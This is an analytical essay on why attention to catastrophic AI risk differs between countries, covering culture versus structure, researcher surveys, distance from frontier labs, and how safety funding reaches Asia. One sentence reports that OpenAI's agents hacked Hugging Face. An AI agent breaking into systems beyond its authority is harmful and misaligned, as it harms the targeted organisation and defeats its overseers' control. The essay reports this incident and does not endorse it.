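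### Overstated differences in AI ethics

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues raised similar doubts in AI ethics, in a 2020 paper on barriers to cross-cultural cooperation. They argued that misunderstanding damages trust between East Asia and the West more than people suppose, and that fundamental disagreement damages it less. One of their examples was Western accounts of China's social credit system, many of which described a patchwork of local and sectoral schemes as a single score for every citizen. Even where values differ, they argued, people can often agree on a practical rule for different reasons, so a difference in philosophy need not produce a difference in policy.

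In the same year, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned that a government or company can appeal to local culture to excuse a practice, for example by saying that its people do not value privacy. Wong still thinks that cultural values matter for the ethics of AI, and argues that a human rights approach is incomplete without them. His warning also applies to catastrophic risk. A ministry that wants no constraints on domestic developers would have a motive to say that fear of AI is foreign to its people, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for a report on public opinion.

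### Structure first, then culture

In 1979 the political scientists David Elkins and Richard Simeon proposed invoking culture only after checking whether institutions and social structure account for a difference. Suppose that Japan has fewer researchers on loss of control than Britain. Before citing Shinto as a cause, an investigator should compare Japanese and British researchers who have similar jobs, funding and access to models. If the gap disappears, culture isn't needed to explain it. Any gap that remains could be due to culture or to another factor that the investigator hasn't checked. Hofstede accepts something close to this rule, writing that in many practical cases culture is "redundant" and that economic, political or institutional factors explain more.

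The rule is biased because it attributes to structure every effect that the two kinds of cause share. Culture can work through institutions, and Hofstede describes the relation between the two at the national level as circular. If Japanese ministries prefer non-binding rules partly because of older habits of consensus, then comparing only countries with non-binding rules removes part of culture's effect. An alternative is to use each kind of cause to explain different aspects of the outcome. *American Exceptionalism and Social Security* (2009) does this for American welfare policy, explaining some aspects by cultural variables and others by structural ones. The narrower claim that culture affects which risks seem natural to discuss also uses culture to explain only part of the outcome.

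The sociologist Ann Swidler gave culturalists their best way to avoid essentialism. In a 1986 article she argued that culture resembles a tool kit of stories, habits and skills from which people choose as they solve problems, more than a set of values that push everyone towards the same ends. On this view a Japanese robot company can use animism to sell a pet, while Yamakawa and his colleagues use it to think about living alongside a superintelligence. Swidler's account allows for disagreement within a country and for rapid change. Its weakness is that a large tool kit fits almost any behaviour, so someone who uses it to explain the low profile of catastrophic risk must say which stories, habits or skills are missing, or why people did not use them.

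Structural explanations can be just as post hoc, because the same fact can explain opposite outcomes. A country without a frontier lab might neglect loss of control because few of its engineers have seen the strongest models, or focus on it because the country bears the danger and earns none of the profit. A state behind the frontier might avoid safety rules to catch up, or adopt them early to make its products trusted. Diplomats from a middle power might take up catastrophic risk to win influence, or avoid it to stay on good terms with Washington and Beijing. Structural explanations are still easier to check against the order of events, because grants, laboratories and summits are easier to date than values.

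### People who move

Migration separates some of the causes that a comparison between countries mixes together. A person who moves from Seoul to San Francisco changes employer, funding, colleagues and access to models within days, but still grew up in Seoul. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel used the same idea to study United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity once let them ignore parking fines. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid, which suggests that they had brought a norm with them. When the city gained the power to confiscate diplomatic plates in 2002, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent, so enforcement outweighed the norm.

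For AI researchers, the two simplest hypotheses differ on the people who have moved.

| Where researchers grew up and studied | Where they work | Concern if early culture decides | Concern if the workplace decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | Low | Low |
| Japan | United States | Low, fading slowly | High within a few years |
| United States | United States | High | High |
| United States | Japan | High | Low |

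Emigrants are an imperfect test of cultural explanations because they may have been unusual before they left, and someone already alarmed about AI has a reason to move to where the jobs are. If emigrants quickly adopted San Francisco's worries, the result would also be ambiguous, because they may be responding to the city's stories and social circles as much as to its salaries. Such convergence would be strong evidence against explanations based on durable childhood values, but only weak evidence against culture in Swidler's sense.

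Surveys of AI researchers come closest to providing the data. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a combined forecast of 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for those from North America. The median forecast was 28 years for respondents from China and 76 for those from the United States. Respondents' seniority and citation counts did not predict their forecasts.

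That gap is hard to reconcile with one common explanation, low awareness of how fast AI is advancing. Yamakawa lists this among the reasons for Japanese passivity, and awareness may well be low among officials and the public. But the Asian researchers in this survey expected human-level AI much sooner than their American counterparts did. If concern followed from expecting powerful AI soon, they should have been more worried. They may have thought it would go well, or thought about it in connection with jobs and growth. The regional forecasts cannot distinguish these possibilities because they cover timing, not danger.

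Successive editions of the survey asked nearly the same questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The October 2023 edition reached 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that those who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This figure does not show that the earlier 44-year gap had narrowed, because the earlier comparison was with North Americans only and the later one was with all other regions combined. The journal version of the 2023 results puts the overall forecast for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI at 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in the 2022 edition and a larger difference than the 11-year gap between regions.

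These forecasts are also sensitive to wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found that asking for the year in which the chance reaches a given level produced timelines 57 per cent shorter than asking for the chance by a given year. This difference is nearly as large as the 2016 gap between Asia and North America. Wording did not cause the regional gap if both regions saw the same mix of questions, but researchers whose answers change this much with phrasing probably do not hold deep cultural convictions about the date.

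The 2016 survey used the place of a respondent's first degree as a proxy for origin, but many of the "Asian" respondents were working outside Asia when they took it. This is the main defect of the data for studying culture, because a single average for people in Beijing and people in California combines the two groups that the migration test compares.

### A fair test

A fair test would first measure the supposed cultural trait separately from nationality. If animism makes people less worried about losing control of AI, then Japanese people with stronger animist beliefs should worry less than other Japanese people, after allowing for age, education and familiarity with AI. Researchers could do this within one country, where laws, funding and distance from frontier labs are much the same for everyone. If animist belief did not predict concern among individuals, defenders of the theory would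 need to explain how it nevertheless shapes the country as a whole.

The comparison of researchers should record where each person grew up, studied and works, and when they moved. Investigators should ask how likely respondents think catastrophe is, and also whether they would work on the risk or raise it with a supervisor, because the reputational mechanism affects what people say more than what they believe. The survey should be available in each respondent's first language, since an English-only survey would over-represent people already close to the English-speaking debate. Before the study begins, the investigators should publish what result would make them give up the cultural explanation.

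The test also needs a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a study needs about 100 people in each. Testing whether the effect of origin differs by that much between two workplaces takes about 200 people in each of four groups, or 800 in all. The 2023 survey had enough respondents overall, but few researchers who trained in the United States work in Japan, so that group would be the hardest to fill.

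Following people before and after they move to another country would address part of the selection problem, but it would be slower. The 2019 survey had only 49 respondents who had answered the same version of the question about when human-level AI would arrive in 2016. That is hardly enough to divide by region, let alone to find people who had changed country in between.

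## Distance from the companies that build frontier models

Another way to separate the effects of culture and circumstance is to compare countries with similar cultures that differ in how close they are to the frontier labs. If distance explains the low profile of catastrophic risk in South Korea or Japan, it should have a similar effect in Canada and Italy, where Shinto is not a plausible explanation.

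### How nearness could raise concern

People who work at a frontier lab use its models before the public does. If they see something alarming, they can complain to managers, lobby officials, or resign and tell the press. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Days later the head of Anthropic called for slower development, and the head of OpenAI agreed. A country without a frontier lab has few people in Coxon's position.

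People in a country without a frontier developer can still hear about catastrophic AI risks. About a week after Coxon's post, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was asked at a Montreal conference whether AI posed an existential risk. Distance therefore reduces the number of insiders a country has more than it reduces what its people know. Insiders at a smaller developer may also disagree with those at a frontier lab. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, sat on the same panel as Solomon and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". Gomez has a commercial motive to resist rules proposed by his larger rivals, who may have a commercial motive for proposing them.

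Legislatures can summon executives and regulators can inspect offices only within their own jurisdictions. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a US Senate committee in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole. A Korean or Australian official who found this convincing could restrict the model's sale at home but could not stop an American company from training it, so they might sensibly concentrate on how local banks and hospitals use AI. This could produce the emphasis on uses over capabilities that Schwab and colleagues found among middle powers, even if every official thought catastrophe was possible.

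A large market gives a government influence over foreign companies. American developers want to sell in the European Union, so the EU can set conditions for them. This gives France, Germany and Italy more influence than their distance from San Francisco would suggest.

Social contact is the hardest of these mechanisms to measure. A reporter in San Francisco meets lab employees socially, and a professor in London may have former students at Google DeepMind. They hear unpublished rumours and doubts, and learn which fears their acquaintances take seriously. If such contact matters, concern should cluster in a few cities, a pattern that national averages would hide. A computer scientist in Kansas might then have as little contact with the labs as one in Osaka.

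### Who gets to test a model before release

A safety institute can influence a model's release only if its staff can test the model beforehand. Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI safety institute, told the news site ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that he still had to secure this "model access" (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He said that developers do not invite his staff to evaluate a model just because they want to, and that the institute would have to win access through diplomacy and rules while improving its own skills.

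Leading companies give Britain's institute new models before release, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*. The institute's staff then test whether the models can assist cyberattacks or provide dangerous biological and chemical information, and whether users can get around the safeguards. They have been testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and in May 2026 Microsoft made agreements with both the British institute and its American counterpart.

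| | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 6 evaluators | More than 100 |
| Computing power | 5 servers with AI chips | National computing resources |
| 2026 budget | ₩8.9 billion | About ₩121.6 billion |

It is hard to tell whether the quality of Britain's institute explains its access to unreleased models or results from it. Companies prefer to share such models with competent testers, and testers become competent by working on them. Britain also has Google DeepMind in London and a close relationship with Washington. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, mentioned both the institute and that relationship when he said Britain was well placed to lead on international safety standards.

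South Korea's strong domestic models have not solved the problem. In January 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis called the country the "clear #3 nation in AI", as ZDNet Korea reported, but ten months later Kim Myung-joo was still asking for access. His staff have assessed the government-backed project to build Korean models, as well as AI that the Korean company Kakao and the National Assembly planned to use. They also test in Korean, because a model's safety results can differ between Korean and English. To an outsider, this looks like an agenda about the reliability of ordinary products, but it may partly reflect which developers were willing to cooperate.

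Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists several strong Chinese open-weight models and estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and late 2025. An institute with enough computing power could therefore test for dangerous capabilities without anyone's permission, though too late to influence the release of the strongest models. Kim Myung-joo also points out that tests of AI agents cost more because they take longer and need more repetition. South Korea's institute has five servers, so its access problem is partly a budget problem. A company's home government can also restrict access, as with the June 2026 export control on Anthropic's Mythos model.

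### Seven Western countries

The strictest measures of distance from the frontier are too coarse to compare countries. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. On its separate index of capabilities, American developers made every leading model from 2023 to late 2025. By that standard, the United States is near the frontier and every other country is equally far from it, so distance measured this way cannot explain any difference between Britain and Italy.

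Epoch AI's wider category of "notable" models covers those that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each from Britain, Canada and France. No other European country had any, including Germany and Italy. The middle of the ranking is unstable, and France had three models in the previous year's count, which Bett (2025) summarises in *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024*.

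The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, scored 40 countries in February 2025 on their institutions, laws, research, international participation and planning for existential risk, among other things. The United States scored 76.0 out of 100, Britain 74.6, Canada 60.1, France 54.5, Germany 49.4, Australia 49.3 and Italy 27.7. The scores fall roughly with distance from the frontier, which fits the explanation. Of these seven countries, only Germany, Australia and Italy had no national safety institute on the index's list.

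But the index measures attention to safety in general. The centre found that none of the 40 governments had a strategy for existential risk, so the countries don't differ on the question most relevant here. Research output doesn't follow the scores closely. Germany produced 1,816 AI safety papers, slightly more than Britain and far more than Canada's 1,055. These counts use a definition of AI safety that includes privacy and robustness.

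### A worked ranking

The illustrative ranking below adds South Korea, Japan and Singapore to the seven Western countries and compares each country's number of notable models in 2025 with its safety score. Countries with equal counts share the average of their ranks. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) helps to separate the countries with no notable models. It lists Germany, Australia, Japan and Singapore, but not Italy, as having produced at least one model trained with more than 10^23 operations.

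| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Rank on models | Safety score, February 2025 | Rank on safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1 | 76.0 | 1 |
| Britain | 1 | 4 | 74.6 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5 | 2 | 70.3 | 3 |
| Japan | None listed | 7.5 | 66.6 | 4 |
| Singapore | None listed | 7.5 | 65.1 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 60.1 | 6 |
| France | 1 | 4 | 54.5 | 7 |
| Germany | None | 7.5 | 49.4 | 8 |
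| Australia | None listed | 7.5 | 49.3 | 9 |
| Italy | None | 10 | 27.7 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The calculation starts by subtracting the average rank, 5.5, from every rank. Multiplying each country's two results together and adding up the products gives 59.5. The squared results add up to 75.5 for models and 82.5 for safety scores, so the correlation is 59.5 ÷ √(75.5 × 82.5), or 0.75.

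Britain is the natural country to recode because Google DeepMind is coded differently in the two columns above. Stanford HAI files the lab's research under Google, while the *Global Index for AI Safety* counts the lab as British when it grades companies on existential safety. Epoch AI's capabilities table lists it as both American and British. Crediting Britain with all twelve of Google's notable models, which is generous, moves it from a tie for third place to second and raises the correlation to 0.82.

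Ranking France last on official attention moves the result further, lowering the correlation to 0.59 with the original model counts. Someone might rank it last if they thought the index scored France too highly, given how its government handled the Paris summit of February 2025. One debatable ranking can therefore change the correlation by about as much as any difference a reader might want to interpret.

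Without the three Asian countries the correlation is 0.95, but this is not reliable evidence for the distance explanation, because there are only seven countries and the index partly rewards a country for having AI companies. Wealth could also produce both strong companies and well-staffed ministries. Japan and Singapore lower the correlation because they scored above Canada and France despite having no notable models listed. On this broad measure they pay more attention to safety than their distance predicts, so the distance explanation would have to account for why so little of that attention goes to catastrophic risk.

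### Canada and France

Canada has few frontier models but a long research tradition. Its researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about catastrophic AI risk. Canada took part in nine of the ten international activities that the *Global Index for AI Safety* tracked, as many as Britain. If a research tradition were enough to keep official attention high, it should have done so in Canada.

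Hinton and Bengio remained as worried as ever, but CityNews reports that warnings about existential risk largely left the headlines after the Trump administration took office and countries including Canada turned to the economic benefits of AI. Canada hosted the G7 summit in Alberta in 2025, and Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the leaders' statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

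Attention returned in 2026. In April, Solomon met Anthropic's representatives after the company withheld its Mythos model from the public, and called that decision "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). In September, while discussing an international board that would test models before release, he said that concerns about "frontier models slipping out of control" were real but not new, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Canada and Germany also announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a new kind of AI that is safe from the start. In October, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada announced during Solomon's visit to London.

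Canada's research tradition hardly changed, so it does not explain why attention fell and rose again. It helps explain how the government acted on its renewed concern, because Bengio already had an organisation it could fund. Germany's contribution shows that a country can also fund a research tradition based elsewhere. Even so, when asked about existential risk in front of the Montreal audience, Solomon replied only that "we take all the risks seriously".

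France is a hard case for the opposite reason. It has Mistral, the strongest European developer apart from DeepMind, though not a frontier one. Mistral's May 2025 model, Medium 3, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, slightly above an Anthropic model from the previous October and about 12 points below OpenAI's o3. If being close to a serious developer raised concern, the French government should have been among the more worried.

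The summit that France hosted in February 2025 moved away from catastrophic risk. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the first summit, at Bletchley Park, focused explicitly on advanced capabilities and extreme risks. The Paris statement prioritised AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, trustworthy and safe. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reports that 61 countries signed it, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain. President Emmanuel Macron still defended the need for rules, so the French government had not lost interest in governing AI but was emphasising other problems.

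A home-grown developer could have two opposite effects. Its engineers can tell ministers what the models do, but the government also gains a company to protect, and a developer trying to catch up has reason to dislike rules that the leaders can more easily comply with. Mistral's behaviour is ambiguous. It was one of four companies out of nine that did not answer a 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The others were Alibaba, DeepSeek and the American frontier lab xAI, so nearness to the frontier does not guarantee openness about safety.

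NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Macron was warning of real risks "to collective security". He gathered about fifty leaders, researchers and company executives, in Paris and online, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to evaluate models for possible loss of control, improve warnings about serious incidents and work on confidential channels for whistleblowers. Better warnings and whistleblower channels would give distant governments some of the information that governments closer to the companies get. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, lists the signatories as the governments of Canada,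 Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands and ten companies, including Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. It remains unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

### Production, research or harm

Canada is known for its AI scientists and France for its AI developer, yet both changed course within a few months of each other. Neither country had just joined the frontier. Closeness to the companies that build frontier models may explain a country's starting level of concern, but something else must explain this change.

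The United States is the hardest case for a simple version of the production argument. It has more frontier labs than any other country, and its scientists, lab employees and senators have been warning about catastrophe for years. But in September 2026 President Donald Trump attributed the calls for regulation to a conspiracy, according to Narcity. Having frontier labs nearby seems to give a country informed people who are willing to speak, but it does not ensure that the government listens to them.

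Norway and Finland are almost the reverse. In the *Global Index for AI Safety* they ranked 28th and 34th of 40 countries, and neither had signed the Bletchley Declaration or the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit. Less than two years later both signed the Paris Call, although neither had a frontier lab. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so this is weak evidence of deep concern, but it shows that official attention can rise far from where companies build the models.

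Incidents fit the timing better. OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Solomon mentioned the episode when discussing the proposed testing board. He did not need a frontier lab in Canada to find it alarming. At the end of November the Canadian government reported an AI-enabled attack on its systems, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days later Solomon called the board more urgent and announced $2 million for Canada's safety institute.

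That money was for cybersecurity, including defences against AI-enabled attacks and more secure AI agents. So a local incident may direct attention towards the kind of harm that has just happened, which in Canada was AI-assisted crime or espionage. Canada had also proposed the board before the attack, so the attack added to an existing sense of urgency. The earlier news from abroad probably did more to draw attention to loss of control.

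African countries are another test of the distance explanation, because none of them is near a frontier lab. Every national AI strategy sampled in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* treats AI as a tool of development. Nigeria connects it with becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a continental hub. Distance could explain that shared emphasis, but not why some countries give safety more attention than others.

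Exposure to harm from AI may also spread faster than proximity to the companies that build it. Kim Myung-joo warned that people who never use AI could suffer from tasks that others delegate to AI agents, and his institute plans to open a portal for reporting AI risks as early as the beginning of 2027. If concern depends on exposure to harm, it should grow in Asia as companies and individuals adopt agents, whether or not more Asian companies start building frontier models.

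## Where effective-altruist and longtermist money goes

People need funding to work on catastrophic AI risk full time. For most of the field's history, that funding has come from a small number of donors, many of them effective altruists or longtermists. If few of their grants reach Asia, the region could have far fewer specialists than Britain even if it had as many worried people.

### How donors build a research field

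Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to two small institutes. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that same year. A few private donors supported this work until 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which mainly distributes money from the foundation Good Ventures, started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023.

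Donors pay for several stages of a career in AI safety. Student groups and short courses introduce people to the subject, and fellowships match the keenest with a mentor. Salaries and scholarships let them continue, and conferences help them find colleagues. Some eventually start organisations that advise governments. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples from its grants. BlueDot Impact's online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. MATS, a mentoring programme, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, although it selects applicants who already want such jobs. Epoch AI, which began in 2022, supplies data that the British government cites.

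Small early grants can matter a great deal, because a group that can't get one won't be in a position to apply for larger grants later. In August 2023 four people with grant budgets from the funding platform Manifund gave $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, the group grew, merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant, the largest that Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. Manifund chose this case to raise money for its own programme, and most small grants don't lead to large ones.

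Early donors also had to back people without the usual signs of credibility because, as Campos and Schiff point out, the field had no university programmes or established credentials. Without these, a recommendation from someone the donor trusts probably counts for a lot, which would favour applicants in Berkeley, Oxford and London over equally able ones in Osaka or Bangalore.

### Who receives the grants

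Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts its AI safety spending in 2025 at $400 million across 226 grants, and Manifund's version of the same table lists $409 million. Either figure is more than the programme had spent in all the years up to 2023. In 2025 the other funders in the bulletin gave about $154 million in total, though the table counts some money twice because funders also give to each other. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $1 billion in 2026.

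The share of this money that reaches Asia depends on how one classifies grants to Western organisations that work there. The best example is FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit with a shared office in Berkeley, which has held events in Asia and opened an office in Singapore in 2026. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*). Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records a further $6.65 million over two years for the same programme and its staff.

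Neither grant description mentions Asia, and the database entries name the recipient but not the country where it will spend the money. Counting the whole 2025 grant as Asian would add about 1.7 percentage points to Asia's share of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending that year, while counting it by the recipient's home country would add nothing. Calculating a reliable share for Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Southeast Asia would require checking where the recipients of all 226 grants did their work.

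A workshop in Singapore may introduce a local researcher to colleagues and potential funders, but it does not pay that researcher's salary afterwards. A grant to a local group can pay salaries, and it also leaves the country with people working on AI safety who know its officials and speak its languages.

AI Safety Asia, a global non-profit founded in 2024, works with Asian governments. Its *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* requested $60,000 to $100,000 to run a session for ministers at the February 2026 summit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a Western fund, offered the full $100,000. Half of the basic $60,000 was for staff and contractors, and the other $40,000 was for a reception with Britain's safety institute and the Canadian research institute Mila.

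The session was about how governments could coordinate in crises such as deepfake fraud, AI-assisted cyberattacks or damage to critical infrastructure. In the proposal, AI Safety Asia says it wants to make Asia a leader in "safe and responsible AI". But an invitation to one of its events, posted by the Philippine government science agency DOST-ASTI, describes it as "dedicated to reducing catastrophic AI risks". The organisation used the milder description with donors and the more alarming one with officials, the reverse of what one might expect, although its emphasis may simply have changed between the two documents.

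Some of the money comes from outside effective altruism. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world, including China.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | FAR.AI, United States | $1.8 million over two years from April 2024 | Events and outreach |
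| Good Ventures | FAR.AI, United States | $6.65 million over two years from April 2025 | Events, outreach and staff |
| Packard Foundation | SAFE AI Forum Institute, United States | $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 | Meetings of scientists |
| AISTOF | AI Safety Asia, global | $100,000 for February 2026 | Ministers' session and reception in India |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 | Six-month scholarships in Buenos Aires |

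Buenos Aires is as far from the frontier labs as Tokyo in every relevant sense, and it still received a grant for the scholarship stage, so distance alone does not rule out a grant. A sum of this size would make a noticeable difference to most of the Japanese groups.

### What Japan's volunteers are asking for

The most detailed figures for any Asian country come from Koskinen, who spent about 120 hours on the finances of Japan's AI safety groups. He directs one of them, AI Safety Tokyo, and calls his figures "estimates by an interested party". He estimates that the groups outside government have the equivalent of 2.5 paid full-time posts between them. Shiba AI, a technical research group with about 35 researchers, has almost no budget, and neither do about 25 independent researchers.

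Koskinen puts the funding gap at $2.1 million and says filling it would raise the number of paid posts to 44 in 2027. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only small sums for venue hire. The state's safety institute received about $56 million in one supplementary budget, but it runs no grant programmes. Other government money for safety research goes through schemes designed for companies.

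His numbers are a little optimistic even by his own assumptions. He puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at about $60,000 a year, so the 41.5 extra posts would cost about $2.5 million before rent, though some may be junior or part-time. He also says that employing a researcher in the United States costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much, but his Japanese figure is an average for researchers of all kinds. People who can do technical work on advanced AI may expect higher pay, especially if American companies are also recruiting in Tokyo.

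Koskinen lists five reasons why people do not get grants, ordered by how prominent they were in applicants' accounts. The first is time, since winning a grant from a Western source can take 50 to 200 hours, or up to five weeks of full-time work, and the grant typically covers only six to twelve months. The second is the odds, because people who expect to need ten or more applications often don't start. Third, many people know of only two funders, and some do not know that foreign funding exists, partly because of language. Fourth, some have research plans that are not yet clear enough. Finally, visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting foreign grants, and Japan has had no local organisation to receive the money for them.

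This list records what applicants believe. The funders who turned them down might put unclear plans first, and that difference matters for the remedy. Koskinen wants to set up a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf and pass the money on. If 20 people each applied to five funders, they would write 100 applications. With the non-profit, they would write 20 and it would write five. This would save time and solve the banking problem, but would do little for weak proposals unless the non-profit also improved them. One refusal could also affect the whole community.

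Ajay, who argues that Japan lacks a research strategy, replied to this appeal. He urges its supporters to work out what Japan is uniquely suited to do before they ask for money. He says salaries and low living costs will not attract talented people who cannot tell which problems Japan wants them to solve. Koskinen's plan includes feedback on applicants' strategies, so the two disagree mainly about whether strategy or funding should come first.

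Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for six months and left the field when they could not find funding. He thinks the true number is two to four times higher. Several of those he knows had already been through MATS or similar programmes, so Western donors had paid to train researchers who then left. In 2026 an annual conference that had begun in Tokyo moved to Oxford, which Koskinen attributes partly to the lack of a funded community to keep it there.

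### Legal limits in India and China

Foreign donors face far stricter rules in India. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act 2010 requires a non-profit to register with the home ministry, or get permission for a particular grant, before it accepts foreign money. To register, a group normally needs to have existed for three years and spent a minimum amount on its main activities, so a group as new as Timaeus was in 2023 would not qualify.

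India's parliament tightened the law in 2020, so organisations can no longer pass foreign contributions to one another and can spend at most 20 per cent of them on administration. Koskinen's proposed intermediary would therefore be illegal in India if it used foreign grants. Companies can still sell services to foreign clients, but this would be awkward for a student group or a small policy institute.

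Since 2017, Chinese law has required foreign non-profits either to register an office with the police, under the sponsorship of an approved official body, or to work through a Chinese partner and file each temporary activity. Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept money from foreign non-profits for activities in the mainland outside these arrangements. For a foreign foundation interested in loss of control of AI, the first difficulty is finding an official body willing to sponsor it.

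These laws help to explain why India and China have few groups funded by foreign grants. They do not explain the shortage in Japan, where the obstacles are practical. They also do not prevent the many billionaires in India and China from funding the work themselves. If no domestic donors do so, the funding explanation is incomplete without another, such as the priority that governments and businesses give to growth.

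Even where the law allows foreign funding, it may be poorly suited to policy work. Coefficient Giving argues that a group's funders affect its credibility, and that a group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European funders. The same reasoning implies that an Indian or Japanese group briefing its own ministries would do better with local donors. A large American grant might pay for more staff but make officials less inclined to listen to them.

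### A phrase in the Philippine record

The Philippines has the most direct reported path from a training programme to a legislature. By Ajay's account, Yanro Ferrer, a legislative researcher and graduate of the first round of an AI governance accelerator there, was the first to put "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record. The measure, House Resolution 971, sought safety standards and mechanisms for risk assessment and oversight.

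The claim rests on Ajay's account, and confirming a first use would require searching both houses' records. Even if he is right about the phrase, the idea had almost certainly reached Congress earlier. In *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate*, Senator Pia Cayetano's explanatory note describes alarm about a superintelligence that could escape human control, gain access to nuclear weapons and pose existential threats to humanity. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25) including design requirement was introduced to Senate* dates the bill to 2 July 2025, in the first days of the current Congress. The House numbers its resolutions in order, and The Post's *Solon seeks to recognize TESDA as key institution* (2026) reported on number 498 in February 2026, so number 971 came later.

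Cayetano attributed the concern to the global scientific and policy communities, an argument a senator's office can pick up from international news without any local training. Ajay also names no donor behind the accelerator, so the case is better evidence that training can reach a legislature than that foreign grants can. Local effective altruists were short of money at one point. Commenters on *EA Philippines needs your help*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised an enthusiastic community that was trying to raise donations through Manifund.

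Training also does not determine which risks people choose to work on. AI Safety Diliman, a group with its own accelerator, presented its participants' projects in May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes one project based on dialogue with Filipino workers whose workplaces are adopting AI. Another examined how countries that mostly use frontier AI rather than build it could write enforceable rules against systemic and cross-border risks. Both projects came out of a programme with "AI safety" in its name, but the first is responsible-AI work, while the second could include loss of control.

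By July 2026, Philippine safety groups were regularly being heard in the House. Ajay reports that one of them, SAIPH, spoke on 13 July to the working group on a proposed AI law. It suggested an institute for technical audits and standards, and protection for whistleblowers at companies that deploy AI. UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place and shows that SAIPH was one of several contributors. University researchers also presented a brief there, which drew on a forum with 138 participants from government, industry and elsewhere.

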